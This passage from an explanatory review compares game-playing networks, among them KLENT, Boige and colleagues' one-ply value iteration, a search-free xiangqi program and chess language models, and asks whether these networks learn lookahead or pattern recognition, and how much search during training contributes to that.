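This result counts against the idea that search targets always speed up learning. They may speed it up per game played, but a search uses hundreds of simulator steps on a single move, and a model-free learner can use those steps to play more games. KLENT's advantage might disappear with more computing power. Ota and colleagues say their results don't establish which method is stronger in the long run. On full-sized Go, they compared KLENT only with AlphaZero's early progress, and it learned about as fast.

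The Gardner chess networks are the most interesting for the question of lookahead because they nearly meet the requirement of equal strength. They share a design, play a form of chess and learn at a similar rate. But Ota and colleagues measured win rates and learning speed, and Liu and Wang use sample games and maps of move probabilities to illustrate QZero's knowledge of territory and tactics. A network could produce all of these results either by looking ahead or by recognising patterns.

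### One step of the rules

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses slightly more of a model. Its network only estimates the value of a position. For each position reached in self-play, a program generates the position after every legal move, evaluates them all with the network, and sets the target to the best result for the player to move, as in the Bellman equation for chess. If a move ends the game, its value comes from the rules. The training program therefore looks ahead, but only by one ply, so this is not model-free learning under the definition used here.

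A network can learn to value longer combinations from targets computed with only one ply of lookahead. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the program tries rook to h4 in the position after the capture. The rules score this move as a win, so the position gets a target of 1. Once the network has learned this, the position in which Black must capture gets a target of −1. Once it has learned that too, the starting position gets a target of 1. After these three rounds, the network can value the three-ply combination correctly, provided that training includes these positions or similar ones.

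Boige and colleagues tested the method on Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, where perfect solvers can check every answer. In both games, the network's values were more accurate than those of their AlphaZero networks, which had trained with up to 512 simulations per move. Training was stable in all 20 runs, although methods that learn from their own estimates in this way have a reputation for diverging. When a program simply played the move with the best value one ply ahead, it lost narrowly to AlphaZero with 512 simulations at Connect Four and beat it clearly at Hex. (On a scale from −1 to 1, its average scores were −0.09 and 0.38.)

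In Othello and 9-by-9 Go, the one-ply player was weaker than an existing AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move. But when Boige and colleagues used their network's values in that program's search, the program became stronger. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning good values. They did not test chess or full-sized Go.

These results concern the value of a position, while most of the evidence from Leela concerns the choice of a move. A program that generates every next position during play also does one ply of lookahead outside the network. Still, the method isolates one benefit of AlphaZero's search, which is that information about distant consequences can reach a network through many short steps, without the training program having to follow a whole line at once.

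### Learning from players who looked ahead

A program can play without search and still owe much of its skill to search during training. *Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search* (Lin, Shu and Chen, 2024) reports a program that ranks among the top 0.1% of human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The program doesn't search when it plays, but its training began with about five million records from the top tenth of players on an online platform and another ten million positions in which a conventional search program had chosen the moves. The input also lists the squares each side's pieces can reach in one move, so the network doesn't have to work out the opponent's possible moves itself.

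Training then continued with PPO, a model-free method, in games against a pool of earlier versions of the network. Many of these games started from openings taken from top human players' games. After the first stage, the network won 65.1% of its games against a search program and ranked in the top 3% of players. After the second, it won 92.5% and ranked in the top 0.1%. The second stage evidently improved the network a great deal, but the network had already learned from a search program's choices. If researchers found lookahead inside it, they would need copies from both stages to tell when the lookahead had appeared. Even then, the second stage might only have strengthened something that the first had started.

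Human games cause the same problem in a less obvious way. Adam Karvonen's 2024 study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined a language model trained on records of chess games. People calculate before they move, so such a model does not provide the missing comparison for Leela, even though no search program produced the moves in human games. A player who gives up a knight on g6 has usually seen the rook mate, but the record contains only the moves. A network that learns to predict the sacrifice is predicting the result of the player's lookahead, just as Leela's network predicts the result of a search.

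The human signal is weaker in some ways, because it gives one move per position instead of a share for every legal move, and people miss tactics that a search would find. It is richer in another way. A language model trains on whole games, so the sacrifice, the capture and the mate follow one another in the same training example, whereas Leela's training treats them as separate positions. If a model trained on such records turned out to look ahead, that would show that learning to predict players can produce lookahead, but not what a network learns from its own wins and losses.

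A language model that receives a list of moves has to work out where the pieces now stand, while Leela's network gets the board as its input. Finding a board inside the language model is therefore evidence that it tracks the current position. That requires knowledge of how moves change the board, which is part of a world model, but it doesn't require lookahead.

Networks that learn directly from a search's output, such as Leela's, AlphaZero's and the transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations, are at the far end of the scale. The name of a learning rule does not show where a network belongs on it. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy trained with a form of policy gradient, the same family of methods as in Sokoban, but with the value of each move taken from a tree search. The learner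 stores these values instead of the visit counts, so the training signal includes the results of a full search even though the update looks model-free.

Their work also gives a real example of how policy gradients neglect unlikely moves, whatever the source of the values. In the game Yavalath, a player wins by making a line of four pieces but loses by making a line of three first. The policy often learned to avoid lines of three before it had a feature for lines of four. A line of four also contains a line of three, so the policy gave winning moves almost no probability. It then learned almost nothing from those moves, no matter how high a value the search gave them.
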